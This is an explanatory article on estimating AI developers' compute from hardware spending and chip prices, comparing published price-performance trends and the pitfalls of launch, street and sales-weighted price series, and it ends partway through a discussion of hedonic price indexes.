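# Estimating AI developers' compute from hardware prices

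## How a hardware price becomes an estimate of compute

AI developers train and run their models on specialised chips, and "compute" is the arithmetic those chips can perform. It is one of the main inputs to AI progress and the largest expense in AI development. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts chips and the computing time to run them at 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading companies for which a breakdown exists. Developers seldom publish how much compute they have, so outside researchers often estimate it from spending. They divide what a developer spends on hardware by the price of a unit of computing speed, which they derive from published chip prices and specifications, so any error in that price carries over into the estimate.

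### Chips, speed and price-performance

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens, but they also suit neural networks, because training consists largely of multiplications and additions that a chip can do in parallel. Manufacturers still sell consumer graphics cards at retail, mainly for games, and Nvidia's GeForce line is the best known. Chips made for AI work in data centres, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), are called accelerators.

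The usual measure of a chip's speed is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP measures the amount of work done, while FLOP/s measures how fast the chip does it. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) gives the example of a GeForce RTX 3090 graphics card, which would complete 1.1 million petaFLOP, or 1.1 × 10²¹ operations, in a year at full capacity. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the card's speed is about 35 trillion FLOP/s.

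Most published speeds are peak figures, which makers calculate from a chip's design. Asya Bergal's *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (AI Impacts, 2020) reproduces the calculation for Nvidia's K40, an older data-centre chip. The K40 has 15 processing blocks with 64 arithmetic units each. Each unit completes two operations per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 745 million cycles a second. Multiplying these numbers gives 1.43 trillion FLOP/s, which matches Nvidia's data sheet. Real programs usually run slower, partly because the arithmetic units have to wait for data from memory or other chips.

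Price-performance is the FLOP/s that one dollar of hardware buys. Its inverse, the price per operation, is the cost of one FLOP/s. The price per operation can fall even as chips become more expensive. Nvidia's flagship AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), but by Epoch AI's figures the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar. Since the H100 costs about six times as much, this implies it is about 100 times as fast.

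### From dollars to operations

Two equations turn a budget into an amount of compute:

Computing speed bought (FLOP/s) = hardware spending ($) × price-performance (FLOP/s per $)

Total operations (FLOP) = computing speed (FLOP/s) × running time (s) × share of peak speed achieved

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on H100s, leaving aside servers, buildings and electricity. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation, called Hopper, for $100 billion. That comes to $25,000 each, as Epoch AI notes in its chip sales documentation, though both of Huang's numbers look rounded. At that price, the developer can buy 40,000 chips. Each has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, so their combined peak is 7.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If the developer runs them for 90 days at 40% of peak, they perform about 2.5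 × 10²⁶ operations, a little over half of Our World in Data's figure for the training of xAI's Grok 3 model. At the launch price of $34,000, the same budget would buy only about 29,000 chips, and the estimate would be a quarter lower.

Many developers rent their chips, so the price is hourly and the first equation changes form. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) applies this form to Anthropic at the end of 2024. It estimates that the company's cloud spending was running at $3.58 billion a year and that one H100's worth of capacity cost $1.95 an hour. Dividing the spending by the hourly price and by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 209,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000. An H100-equivalent is a unit for adding up different chips. For example, a recent TPU with 2.3 times the H100's peak 8-bit speed counts as 2.3.

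### Why outsiders work from prices

Too little information is public to estimate developers' compute by counting their chips, though that would be more direct. Developers "rarely disclose the exact AI chips they have available", according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), which therefore models their compute from electrical power and spending. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its capacity over time, and it reported that capacity in gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Records of individual models and machines also have large gaps. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, found no information about the hardware used for at least 40% of top models. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers an estimated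 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance.

AI developers' finances are easier to trace than their compute. Listed companies report revenue every quarter, and journalists often obtain the accounts of private ones. Josh You put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, in a finding summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Nvidia does not regularly publish how many chips it sells, so Epoch AI estimates the number by dividing the company's revenue by estimated prices. This method can be checked against totals that Nvidia disclosed for sales outside China up to October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million of the next generation, Blackwell, while Nvidia reported 4 million and 3 million. The Blackwell estimate was therefore about 15% too low. The Hopper result is weaker evidence of the method's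 accuracy because Epoch AI had adjusted its Hopper prices partly in response to Nvidia's disclosure.

OpenAI's compute can also be estimated from its published power capacity. Epoch AI's spending and power models give similar estimates for the end of 2025, at 1.64 million and 1.74 million H100-equivalents respectively. For the end of 2024, the spending model's estimate of 506,000 is about a third higher than the power model's 384,000. Neither model counts chips directly, since the power model also relies on assumptions about which chips OpenAI used.

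Another reason forecasters use prices is that they cannot count chips that have not been made yet. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects $1 trillion of data-centre spending in the last year of its table, at a cost of $15,000 per H100-equivalent. This is consistent with its figure of about 60 million H100-equivalents produced that year. The cost in the table's first year is $50,000, so a forecast of this kind depends on how fast the price falls as well as on today's price.

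### How far published rates disagree

Researchers usually express that rate as a doubling time, the years it takes price-performance to double at a constant rate of growth. If the doubling time is *T* years, price-performance grows by a factor of 2^(10/*T*) in ten years. Published values differ a good deal. In an analysis of GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI compared its own result with several others, including a 2018 estimate by the Median Group, Bergal's study, and an assumption from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, which forecast when developers could afford to train a transformative AI model.

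| Source | Doubling time | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Median Group | 1.5 years | about 100-fold |
| Cotra (assumption) | 2.5 years | 16-fold |
| Bergal, 32-bit ("single-precision") numbers | 4.4 years | about 5-fold |

After a decade, a developer with the same hardware budget would be able to buy a hundred times as much speed on one view and five times as much on another. Over two years, the same rates give gains of 2.5-fold and 1.4-fold, which differ by less than a factor of two, so most of the disagreement over the decade comes from compounding.

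The three estimates do not deserve equal weight. Epoch AI found problems in the Median Group's estimates, which the group has since corrected. Cotra's 2.5 years refers to the period around 2025. For 2008 to 2018 she put the doubling time at about three to four years, which is closer to Bergal's estimate than the table suggests. Epoch AI derived the 4.4-year figure from Bergal's work. On her own page, the price per operation falls tenfold in about 12.5 years using the prices makers announce at release, and in about 17 years using the prices retailers and resellers charge later. AI Impacts prefers the slower figure, which implies that operations per dollar double every 5.1 years and grow a little under fourfold per decade.

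Newer estimates still disagree. Epoch AI's regression on GPUs up to 2021 gave a doubling time of 2.46 years, almost exactly what Cotra assumed. For AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025, Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, a doubling time of 1.7 years with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3. This is near the fast end of the range of estimates, but three years is a short period and most of the gain came with a single new generation of chips. The studies cover different years and chips and use different kinds of price, so the spread is probably due partly to their measuring different things and partly to error.

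### Level errors and trend errors

A price series can be wrong about price-performance at one date (a level error) or about how fast price-performance changes (a trend error).

Take a maker that launches a chip with a speed of 100 trillion FLOP/s for $10,000, and four years later launches one with 400 trillion FLOP/s for the same price. A researcher who has only the launch prices sees price-performance rise from 10 to 40 billion FLOP/s per dollar. What large buyers actually get depends on their discounts:

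| Price that buyers pay | First chip (billion FLOP/s per $) | Second chip, four years later | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch price | 10 | 40 | 2.0 years |
| 30% below launch price both times | 14.3 | 57.1 | 2.0 years |
| 30% below, growing to 50% below | 14.3 | 80 | 1.6 years |

With a constant 30% discount, the researcher's figure is 30% too low at both dates, but the doubling time is still right because the discount cancels when one divides the later value by the earlier one. If the discount instead grows by five percentage points a year, so that the figure is 30% too low at the first date and 50% too low at the second, the researcher also underestimates the growth rate. In general, if the discount moves from *d*₀ to *d*₁, true price-performance grows by the growth factor of the launch-price series multiplied by (1 − *d*₀)/(1 − *d*₁), which here is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4.

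Extended over ten years, the two doubling times in the table give gains of 32-fold and about 74-fold. The faster trend, which is the buyers', is correct for the four years it covers, but extending it would be a mistake because part of it comes from changes in the terms of sale that cannot continue indefinitely. For example, a discount that starts at 30% and grows by five points a year reaches 100% after fourteen years, which would make the chips free.

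Using peak speeds may cause an error in the level of an estimate but not in its trend. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) acknowledges that peak performance is generally higher than actual performance, but treats the gap as a roughly constant factor that should not affect the trend. The page gives this as an impression and does not measure the gap. If programmers learned to get more out of each new chip, or if memory speeds fell further behind arithmetic speeds, the gap would change and the trend would be wrong too.

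Whether an error in the price level or in the price trend matters more depends on the question. An estimate of what a developer could buy last year depends on the level and hardly at all on the trend. In a ten-year forecast, a starting price that is 30% off shifts the result by only about half of one doubling, but using a doubling time of 1.5 years instead of 2.5 inflates it sixfold. Level errors are also easier to correct. One reliable transaction price, meaning what a particular buyer paid, corrects the level at its date, whereas correcting the trend takes at least two such prices, some years apart and for comparable buyers.

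### Operations and AI services

The price per operation is easy to confuse with the price of using AI, which has fallen much faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen 13-fold a year, about six times as fast as the price of compute by their estimate. In early 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

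Hardware accounts for only part of such a fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark performance drops by a factor of five to ten a year, and attributes the drop to economic forces and more efficient algorithms as well as better hardware. A newer model may need far fewer operations to answer the same question, and a seller facing competition may accept a lower margin. The fall in service prices also depends heavily on the task. An earlier study that the paper cites found that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

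If hardware speed per dollar grows 49% a year, an unchanged hardware budget buys 2.2 times as much speed after two years. A researcher who mistakenly used the service price, which falls 13-fold a year, would calculate 169 times as much and overestimate the number of chips the developer could have bought by a factor of about 76.

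## Launch prices and the prices buyers pay

A chip's launch price is the price its maker announces at release. Street prices are those at which retailers and resellers then offer the chip, and they can change daily. A transaction price is what a particular buyer paid after discounts and other terms. Estimating a developer's compute requires transaction prices, but these are the hardest to find, so most published price series use launch prices and a few use street prices.

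### Who records each price

Makers of consumer graphics cards announce launch prices, and databases such as TechPowerUp record them. Data-centre chips often have no announced price. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that Nvidia typically gives no official retail price for its high-end chips, and that corporate customers and distributors often negotiate bulk deals. The paper describes the launch price of such a chip as "more of a theoretical economic notion" than a published number. The researchers gathered what prices they could from online databases, other websites and Epoch AI's hardware dataset, but still had to drop about a third of their 102 GPUs from the per-dollar analysis.

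Epoch AI takes the release prices in that dataset from hardware catalogues, news reports and other documents. For example, it lists Nvidia's A100 at $15,000. These prices leave out bulk discounts. Researchers also reuse one another's price data, so two studies of data-centre chips may rely on the same few prices. If they do, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

Chips without a known price could also differ from the rest. Epoch AI's analysis of GPUs released up to 2021 had prices for 470 models. To check for such differences, Epoch AI collected speeds for 1,848 models. The models with prices tended to be faster, but speed grew at almost the same rate in both sets. The missing prices could still have followed a different trend.

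Street prices come from websites that track what shops charge. These include price-comparison sites such as PCPartPicker and Geizhals, and Passmark, which lists prices next to its benchmark results for processors and graphics cards.

Buyers and sellers know their transaction prices but seldom publish them, so government statisticians ask for them. When the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles its producer price index, it asks companies for realistic transaction prices, including discounts and rebates, and accepts list prices only as an exception. The BLS had learned from the steel industry how far the two can diverge. *The Problem of List Prices in the Producer Price Index* (Betsock and Gerduk, 1993) describes how steelmakers' list prices failed to follow transaction prices, especially over the business cycle. A gap between list and transaction prices that varies with demand causes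 a trend error.

The closest thing to a record of transaction prices for AI chips is the data Epoch AI used to estimate that performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. For chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, Epoch AI used reported sale prices, executives' statements and the value of orders, and took the geometric mean where it had only a range. It priced Nvidia's H100, which was sold over several years, at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. It gave every other chip a single price throughout, so the data leave out any later price cuts on those chips. Google and Amazon did not sell their chips directly in this period, so Epoch AI estimated what they paid their manufacturing partners.

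### Price cuts and shortages

Launch prices can overstate the price of old chips because they leave out later cuts. They can also understate the price of new chips, because buyers pay a premium when a new chip is scarce.

The Radeon HD 5850 went through both stages. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics cards, released it in autumn 2009 at $259. AnandTech listed it with 1,440 arithmetic units running at 725 million cycles a second. At two operations per unit per cycle, its peak speed was 2.09 trillion FLOP/s, or 8.1 billion FLOP/s per dollar at the launch price.

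Few people could buy one at that price. *Radeon 5800 Series* (Smith, 2009) found the card out of stock almost everywhere in early November. The share of usable chips from the factory had reportedly dropped from 60% to 40%. AMD expected the suggested price to rise to about $279, but Smith thought $300 or higher was realistic. TechSpot later reported that the card was still selling for around $50 above its suggested price as supplies recovered.

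At $300, the HD 5850 provided only 7.0 billion FLOP/s per dollar. Smith could buy an older AMD card, the HD 4890, for $170. With 800 units at 850 million cycles a second, it provided 8.0 billion FLOP/s per dollar, so its computing power was cheaper. A researcher with only launch prices would have wrongly picked the HD 5850, but their estimate of FLOP/s per dollar would have been almost right, at 8.1 billion instead of 8.0 billion. Ignoring the premium on the new card happened to offset ignoring the low price of the old one.

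By March 2011 the HD 5850 sold for $184.90, which gives 11.3 billion FLOP/s per dollar. That is 40% more than the figure calculated from its launch price, and this time nothing offset the error from using the launch price.

### When the error bends the trend

The effect of such errors on the growth rate depends on whether they repeat from one chip to the next. Suppose a maker launches two chips two years apart, both at $400. The first has a peak speed of 4 trillion FLOP/s and the second 8 trillion. The table compares the chips at the same age under different street prices.

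| What buyers pay | First chip (billion FLOP/s per $) | Second chip, two years later | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 for both (the launch price) | 10 | 20 | 2.0 years |
| $250 for both, after price cuts | 16 | 32 | 2.0 years |
| $500 for both, in a shortage | 8 | 16 | 2.0 years |
| $250 for the first, $400 for the second | 16 | 20 | 6.2 years |
| $400 for the first, $500 for the second | 10 | 16 | 2.9 years |

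An equal price cut or shortage premium on both chips does not change the trend, just as a constant discount does not. If the maker cuts the price of only the first chip, price-performance grows by only a quarter in two years, although it doubles when calculated from launch prices. A shortage that affects only the second chip also slows the true trend, though by less.

Street prices can distort the trend even if the maker discounts every chip in the same way. A street-price series might begin when the best buy is an old chip at a reduced price and end when the best buy is a new chip at full price. Growth between those dates will look slow because only the starting price is discounted. The effect is smaller in a longer series, because the same one-off difference is spread over more years.

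Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) faced the same problem with Intel's processors in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* By the end of the period they studied, Intel's list price for a chip hardly fell as the chip aged. They argue that a price index built from prices at introduction can be free of bias even if buyers get hidden discounts, as long as the discounts do not vary systematically over time or across models. That condition is demanding, and they could not check it because Intel does not release transaction prices for individual chips.

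They nevertheless preferred early prices to prices from a chip's whole life, and used each model's first four quarterly prices. One reason was that Intel might be giving selected buyers larger discounts as a chip aged without changing its list price, which would make list prices less accurate for older chips. Street prices for graphics cards should have less of this problem, because retailers do lower them as the cards age, as they did for the HD 5850.

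### AI Impacts' two studies

The research group AI Impacts has compared launch prices with street prices twice. Its 2017 study used two small datasets. The first combined peak speeds with what appeared to be launch prices, mostly from Wikipedia. AI Impacts judged from a chart of these that the price per operation was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years. The second came from archived copies of Passmark's list of the best-value graphics cards, which gave prices on the day of each copy and measured performance with Passmark's own benchmark. AI Impacts excluded the very best scores, because they appeared and disappeared in a way that real technical progress would not, and tracked the 95th percentile of the top 50 cards. On that measure, the price of a given level of performance fell tenfold every 12 years. Since this rate is within the 10-to-16-year range from the first dataset, the study did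 not show whether the kind of price made any difference.

Asya Bergal's study, which AI Impacts published in 2020, used far more data. For launch prices, she collected GPUs from Wikipedia's lists and from searches for popular models, converted the prices to 2019 dollars, and recorded the lowest price per FLOP/s every ten days. The best value she found was 3 cents per billion FLOP/s, in 2017. To test whether she had missed a better one, she offered a $20 bounty in a Facebook group of about 750 people, and nobody claimed it in two months.

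For street prices, Bergal scraped 38,138 price points for 352 GPUs from Passmark, covering 2011 to early 2020, and matched them to peak speeds from TechPowerUp. Where Passmark's name could refer to two cards, she assumed the slower or earlier one. She treated each price as valid only at the time Passmark recorded it. She then took four steps:

1. She divided the data into periods of 10 days for 32-bit numbers and 30 days for 16-bit numbers, for which she had fewer prices.
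2. In each period she removed the cheapest 5% of the data, measured by price per operation.
3. She took the lowest price per operation that remained.
4. She fitted an exponential trend, which is a straight line through the logarithms of these minimums.

A straight line through the prices themselves fitted fairly well too. Bergal chose the exponential because computing prices had followed one in the past.

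She ran the analysis for 32-bit ("single-precision") numbers, 16-bit ("half-precision") numbers, and half-precision multiply-adds, a combined operation that newer chips have special circuits for. The last two columns of the table show the gain in price-performance over ten years at her rates.

| Operation | Years per tenfold fall, launch prices | Years per tenfold fall, street prices | Ten-year gain, launch prices | Ten-year gain, street prices |
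|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 12.5 | 17 | 6.3-fold | 3.9-fold |
| Half precision | 8 | 10 | 18-fold | 10-fold |
| Half-precision multiply-add | 4 | 4.5 | about 320-fold | about 170-fold |

The rows differ partly because chipmakers were devoting more of each chip to half-precision arithmetic, so the effect of using launch prices rather than street prices can be seen only within a row. Launch prices give the faster fall in every row. A forecaster using them would expect 1.6 to 1.9 times as much speed per dollar after ten years as one using street prices. The half-year difference in the bottom row has a larger effect than the 4.5-year difference in the top row because price-performance compounds much faster in the bottom row.

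The single-precision gap is based on the most data. The half-precision street prices cover only 2015 to early 2020. For multiply-adds, the 95% interval on the street-price result runs from 4 to 5.2 years, so it reaches down to the launch-price result. Epoch AI also objects that Bergal's multiply-add trend is based on nine data points, too few for a confident estimate.

### Why the street-price trend is flatter

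Part of the single-precision gap arises because the two series start at different times, the launch-price series in November 2007 and the street-price series in March 2011. When Bergal restricted the launch prices to 2011–2019, the time for a tenfold fall rose from 12.5 years to 13.5, which accounts for one year of the 4.5-year gap. The two half-precision series start within four months of each other, so different dates can explain little of the half-precision gap.

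Most of the rest seems to come from the starting point. At the start of 2011, the cheapest card at launch prices cost about 13.5 cents per billion FLOP/s in 2019 dollars, while the cheapest at street prices cost about 10 cents, roughly a quarter less. That second card was the HD 5850, then about a year and a half old and selling for $184.90. Bergal checked the prices around it in case such a low price was a data error, and found that the card's price had fallen quickly from $259 and then stayed below $200.

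In a rough calculation, the launch-price trend starts at 13.5 cents and falls tenfold per 13.5 years, reaching 3.0 cents by January 2020. The street-price trend starts about a quarter lower, at 10 cents, and falls tenfold per 17 years, which also brings it to 3.0 cents by then. The street-price line has to be flatter because it starts lower and ends at the same price. The calculation assumes that the fitted lines pass exactly through the starting prices, which they may not, but the match is close enough that the starting point is the likely explanation for the difference in slope.

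AI Impacts prefers the street-price result because launch prices do not account for existing GPUs becoming cheaper. That is a good reason to trust street prices for the level, but a weaker one for the trend, which changes only if the best buy was further below launch prices in 2011 than in 2020. Such a narrowing may reflect a lasting change in how retailers price old cards, or it may be an accident of where the data begin and end. A fit that stops in 2016, before cryptocurrency miners drove prices up, still gives 16 years, so unusually high prices at the end are not the main cause. But that fit still includes the low prices at the start.

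If the data had begun a year earlier, when the HD 5850 still cost more than its launch price, the street-price line might well have been steeper. The slower rate therefore reasonably describes the prices shoppers faced between 2011 and 2020, but forecasters have less reason to project it into later years.

### How far to trust the street prices

Bergal's street prices effectively come from one source, Passmark, which appears to take them from Amazon, Newegg and eBay, probably only from their US sites. Passmark lists prices at irregular intervals. If it checks them regularly but records only large changes, periods of rapid change will be overrepresented in the data.

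Bergal checked the Passmark prices against a second dataset, from the data-sharing site Kaggle. It has 319,147 price points for 284 GPUs, which someone scraped from three price-comparison sites between 2013 and 2018. Some of the prices are clearly wrong. For example, the dataset lists very cheap offers in 2014 for the FirePro S7150, a card that did not exist until 2016. Bergal therefore left the Kaggle prices out of her main analysis and checked only whether the Passmark prices looked like a subset of them, which they roughly did.

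This check supports the individual prices more than the trend. According to a footnote, the Kaggle data alone give a tenfold fall about every 12 years, and the two datasets combined give one about every 16. The Kaggle figure is close to the launch-price result of 12.5 years. The Kaggle data cover fewer years and include the faulty prices, so they do not refute the 17-year estimate, but they do suggest that the uncertainty is wider than Bergal's 95% interval of 16.3 to 18.1 years. She calculated that interval by refitting the trend to random resamples of the Passmark data, which accounts for noise within that dataset but not for how the trend might differ with prices from other shops.

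Another weakness is that the listings don't include quantities. Shortly after the HD 5850's launch, HEXUS found that Newegg had a single card in stock at the suggested price of $259.99, while other versions were available only for pre-order. In a price dataset, that one card would look the same as a listing with thousands of cards available. Byrne and colleagues point out that when an old chip's price stays the same while newer chips improve, fewer people buy it, but an unweighted index still gives its price the same weight. Bergal's method uses only the lowest price in each period, which excludes overpriced old cards but makes the method more vulnerable to a very low price that only a few people could get. The listings also don't show what a company pays when it buys in bulk, which Bergal acknowledges may be the more interesting price.

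She removed the cheapest 5% of the data because it contained brief dips in which a GPU sold unusually cheaply. The dips she checked at random seemed to involve one card or a small batch. A developer cannot build a data centre from such offers, so leaving them out makes sense, but the choice of 5% is a judgement. If spread evenly over the nine years, the 38,138 prices come to about 120 in each ten-day period, so the cut removes the six cheapest and the trend follows the seventh. This works as intended if those six are mistakes or clearance offers, but it would wrongly exclude the best price of the period if that price belonged to a widely available card that appeared only five or six times.

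If the share of bad prices stays the same, a wrong cut-off mostly shifts the estimated price level rather than the trend. But that share may have changed over the nine years as online marketplaces grew and attracted more small sellers. A fixed 5% cut would then remove too many genuine bargains in some years and too few false ones in others, which would distort the trend. Records of how many cards each seller had at each price would solve this problem, because a researcher could drop small batches directly.

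## New chip generations and how to compare them

The chips on sale keep changing, so a researcher measuring growth in price-performance has to decide which chips to compare from one year to the next. They can include every chip released, only the cheapest per operation, or only those that AI developers use, or they can weight each chip by its sales. These choices can give quite different growth rates, even from the same complete records of what buyers paid.

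### Why price-performance rises in steps

A chip's peak speed stays the same after its release, and its price often changes little, so most of the improvement in computing power per dollar comes from new models. Epoch AI estimates that the H100's computing power per dollar rose 25% between early 2023 and late 2025, after adjusting for inflation. The GB200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, already offered 1.9 times as much per dollar as the H100 when it went on sale in the last quarter of 2024. Speed rises much faster than price from one chip to the next. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that release prices of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled roughly every five years, while their speed with 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years.

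Because of these steps, a measured growth rate depends on its start and end dates. Suppose a maker releases a chip every two years, always at the same price and twice as fast as the one before. Price-performance then doubles every two years, but a researcher who compares the best chip on sale at two dates may get a very different answer:

| Period measured | New chips in the period | Gain | Apparent doubling time |
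|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 years, from just after one release to just before the next | 0 | none | never doubles |
| 2.2 years, from just before one release to just after the next | 2 | 4-fold | 1.1 years |
| 9.8 years, from just after a release to just before another | 4 | 16-fold | 2.45 years |
| 10.2 years, from just before a release to just after another | 6 | 64-fold | 1.7 years |

A longer series reduces the error, as does starting and ending at the same point in the release cycle, for example by comparing two flagship chips when each was new. In 2025 dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016. Epoch AI estimates its performance, adjusted for number format, at roughly 200 times the P100's, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective. The chips are about nine years apart, so price-performance doubled about every 1.7 years.

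### Which chips to count

In 2022, Epoch AI merged the Median Group's list of 223 GPUs with an academic dataset of 413 and removed duplicates and cards from before 2006, which left 470 GPUs released up to 2021. It calculated growth rates for three selections of these GPUs by fitting exponential trends to their 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar. The last column of the table extends each trend, and the ends of its interval, over ten years.

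| GPUs counted | Number | Doubling time (95% interval) | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 years (2.24–2.72) | 17-fold (13 to 22) |
| Used in AI research | 26 | 2.07 years (1.54–3.13) | 28-fold (9 to 90) |
| Best value each month | 57 | 2.95 years (2.54–3.52) | 10-fold (7 to 15) |

The trend for all GPUs uses the most data, covering 470 GPUs, and has the narrowest interval. But it gives every GPU equal weight regardless of how many were sold, and many were never serious candidates for AI work.

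Selecting each month's best GPU comes closest to a running minimum, the lowest price per operation any chip has reached so far. This series stays flat until a new chip sets a lower price. It suits a buyer who always picks the cheapest computing power and can get as much as they want. A single price wrongly recorded as too low distorts the series until a real chip beats it.

Epoch AI found that the best GPUs improved significantly more slowly than GPUs in general. Over 15 years, the two trends imply gains of about 34-fold for the best GPUs and 68-fold for all GPUs, so the best chips' lead over typical ones would have halved. Typical chips cannot overtake the best ones, so the faster trend cannot continue indefinitely. This is a reason to give the slower trend some weight in long forecasts, although Epoch AI prefers the faster one, a doubling about every 2.5 years.

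Epoch AI looked for the GPUs used in AI by going through 75 papers that introduced milestone models. It found 42 types of GPU, 26 of which were in the dataset. These chips improved fastest, but there were too few of them for the difference from the overall trend to be statistically significant. Epoch AI warns that the faster rate may reflect a change in purchasing. The older GPUs in this group offered middling value for their time, while the newest were among the best available, which is what we would expect if laboratories had begun spending more on top hardware.

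A switch from average chips to better ones can look like technical progress. Suppose the price-performance of all GPUs doubles every 2.5 years, a 16-fold gain in a decade. If laboratories start the decade with average chips and end it with chips 50% better than average, the chips they use improve 24-fold, and the apparent doubling time is 2.2 years. The 24-fold gain is the right figure for estimating those laboratories' compute, because they did get that much more for each dollar. But projecting it forward would be a mistake, because a laboratory that already buys the best chips cannot make the same switch again.

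### Weighting chips by sales

Epoch AI's 2026 series avoids having to select chips by weighting 24 types of AI chip by their sales. For each quarter *Q* it calculates:

Performance per dollar (*Q*) = Σ (performance of chip *i* × units sold) / Σ (price of chip *i* × units sold)

The average performance per dollar of the chips sold in a quarter is their total computing power divided by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Each chip therefore counts according to its share of spending. Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand, which adjusts for number format.

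On this measure, performance per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. The table, calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly data, shows how buyers' move to Blackwell chips drove the increase. An average of 1 equals the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price.

| Quarter | Spending on H100 and H200 | Spending on GB200 and GB300 | Average performance per dollar |
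|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 48% | 0% | 0.92 |
| 2024 Q1 | 72% | 0% | 0.94 |
| 2024 Q3 | 71% | 0% | 1.03 |
| 2024 Q4 | 51% | 20% | 1.29 |
| 2025 Q1 | 21% | 47% | 1.60 |
| 2025 Q2 | 14% | 60% | 1.96 |
| 2025 Q3 | 7% | 72% | 2.27 |
| 2025 Q4 | 1% | 79% | 2.32 |

Buyers take time to switch to a new generation of chips, so performance per dollar weighted by sales rises over about a year instead of jumping all at once. Growth is still uneven. It was only 6% a year until mid-2024 and about 100% a year after that. Chips bought in 2024 offered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more than those bought in 2024.

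Epoch AI's headline figure of 49% a year comes from fitting one exponential trend to all 12 quarters. Annualising the growth from the first quarter to the last gives 40%. The trend line is steeper because the fit uses every quarter, including the flat stretch at the start and the high values throughout 2025.

The choice of rate has large consequences even over two years. The table starts from a hardware budget that buys one million H100-equivalents today.

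| Annual growth in performance per dollar | H100-equivalents for the same budget in two years |
|---|---|
| 6% (2023 to mid-2024) | 1.1 million |
| 36% (low end of the 90% interval) | 1.8 million |
| 49% (whole period) | 2.2 million |
| 66% (high end of the 90% interval) | 2.8 million |
| 100% (after mid-2024) | 4.0 million |

The interval of 36% to 66% expresses uncertainty about the average growth rate in this period, and a forecast for two particular years could easily fall outside it. Growth was close to 6% for a year or more between chip generations, and close to 100% for a year or more during a changeover that was nearly complete by the end of 2025, when growth slowed to 2.5% in a quarter. Neither rate is a good default. The 49% rate is the most reasonable of the three for a period that includes both phases, and it roughly matches the nine-year comparison of the P100 and GB300. A forecaster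 who knows when the next generation will reach buyers in volume can do better than any constant rate.

A running minimum can differ widely from what buyers get, as the same data show. Google's TPU v6e entered the series in the third quarter of 2024 with 5.7 times the performance per dollar of the reference H100, and no other chip in the series had overtaken it by the end of 2025. A running minimum would therefore have stayed almost flat while the average more than doubled. Yet the TPU v6e accounted for only about 0.5% of spending in its first quarter and 3% in the last quarter of the series. Epoch AI also used the price Google pays its manufacturing partners, which other developers could not get.

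A sales-weighted average still depends on whose purchases it includes. In early 2025, about 11% of spending went to the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. Without it, that quarter's average would have been 9% higher. An analyst estimating an American developer's compute should leave out the H20 and, ideally, use the developer's own mix of chips.

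### Matched-model and hedonic indexes

Economists have two standard methods for tracking prices when products change. A matched-model index averages the price changes of all products on sale in both of the periods being compared. A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how price depends on characteristics such as speed, and then measures how the price of a given level of quality changes over time.

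The difference is easiest to see in an example with four chips:

| Chip | Speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | $5,000 | withdrawn |
| B | 200 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| C | 200 | not yet on sale | $5,000 |
| D | 400 | not yet on sale | $10,000 |

Only chip B is on sale in both years. Its price does not change, so a matched-model index shows no change either, even though the new chips offer twice as much speed per dollar.

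A simple hedonic index comes from the regression

log(price) = *a* + *b* × log(speed) + *d* × (1 in year 2, 0 in year 1)

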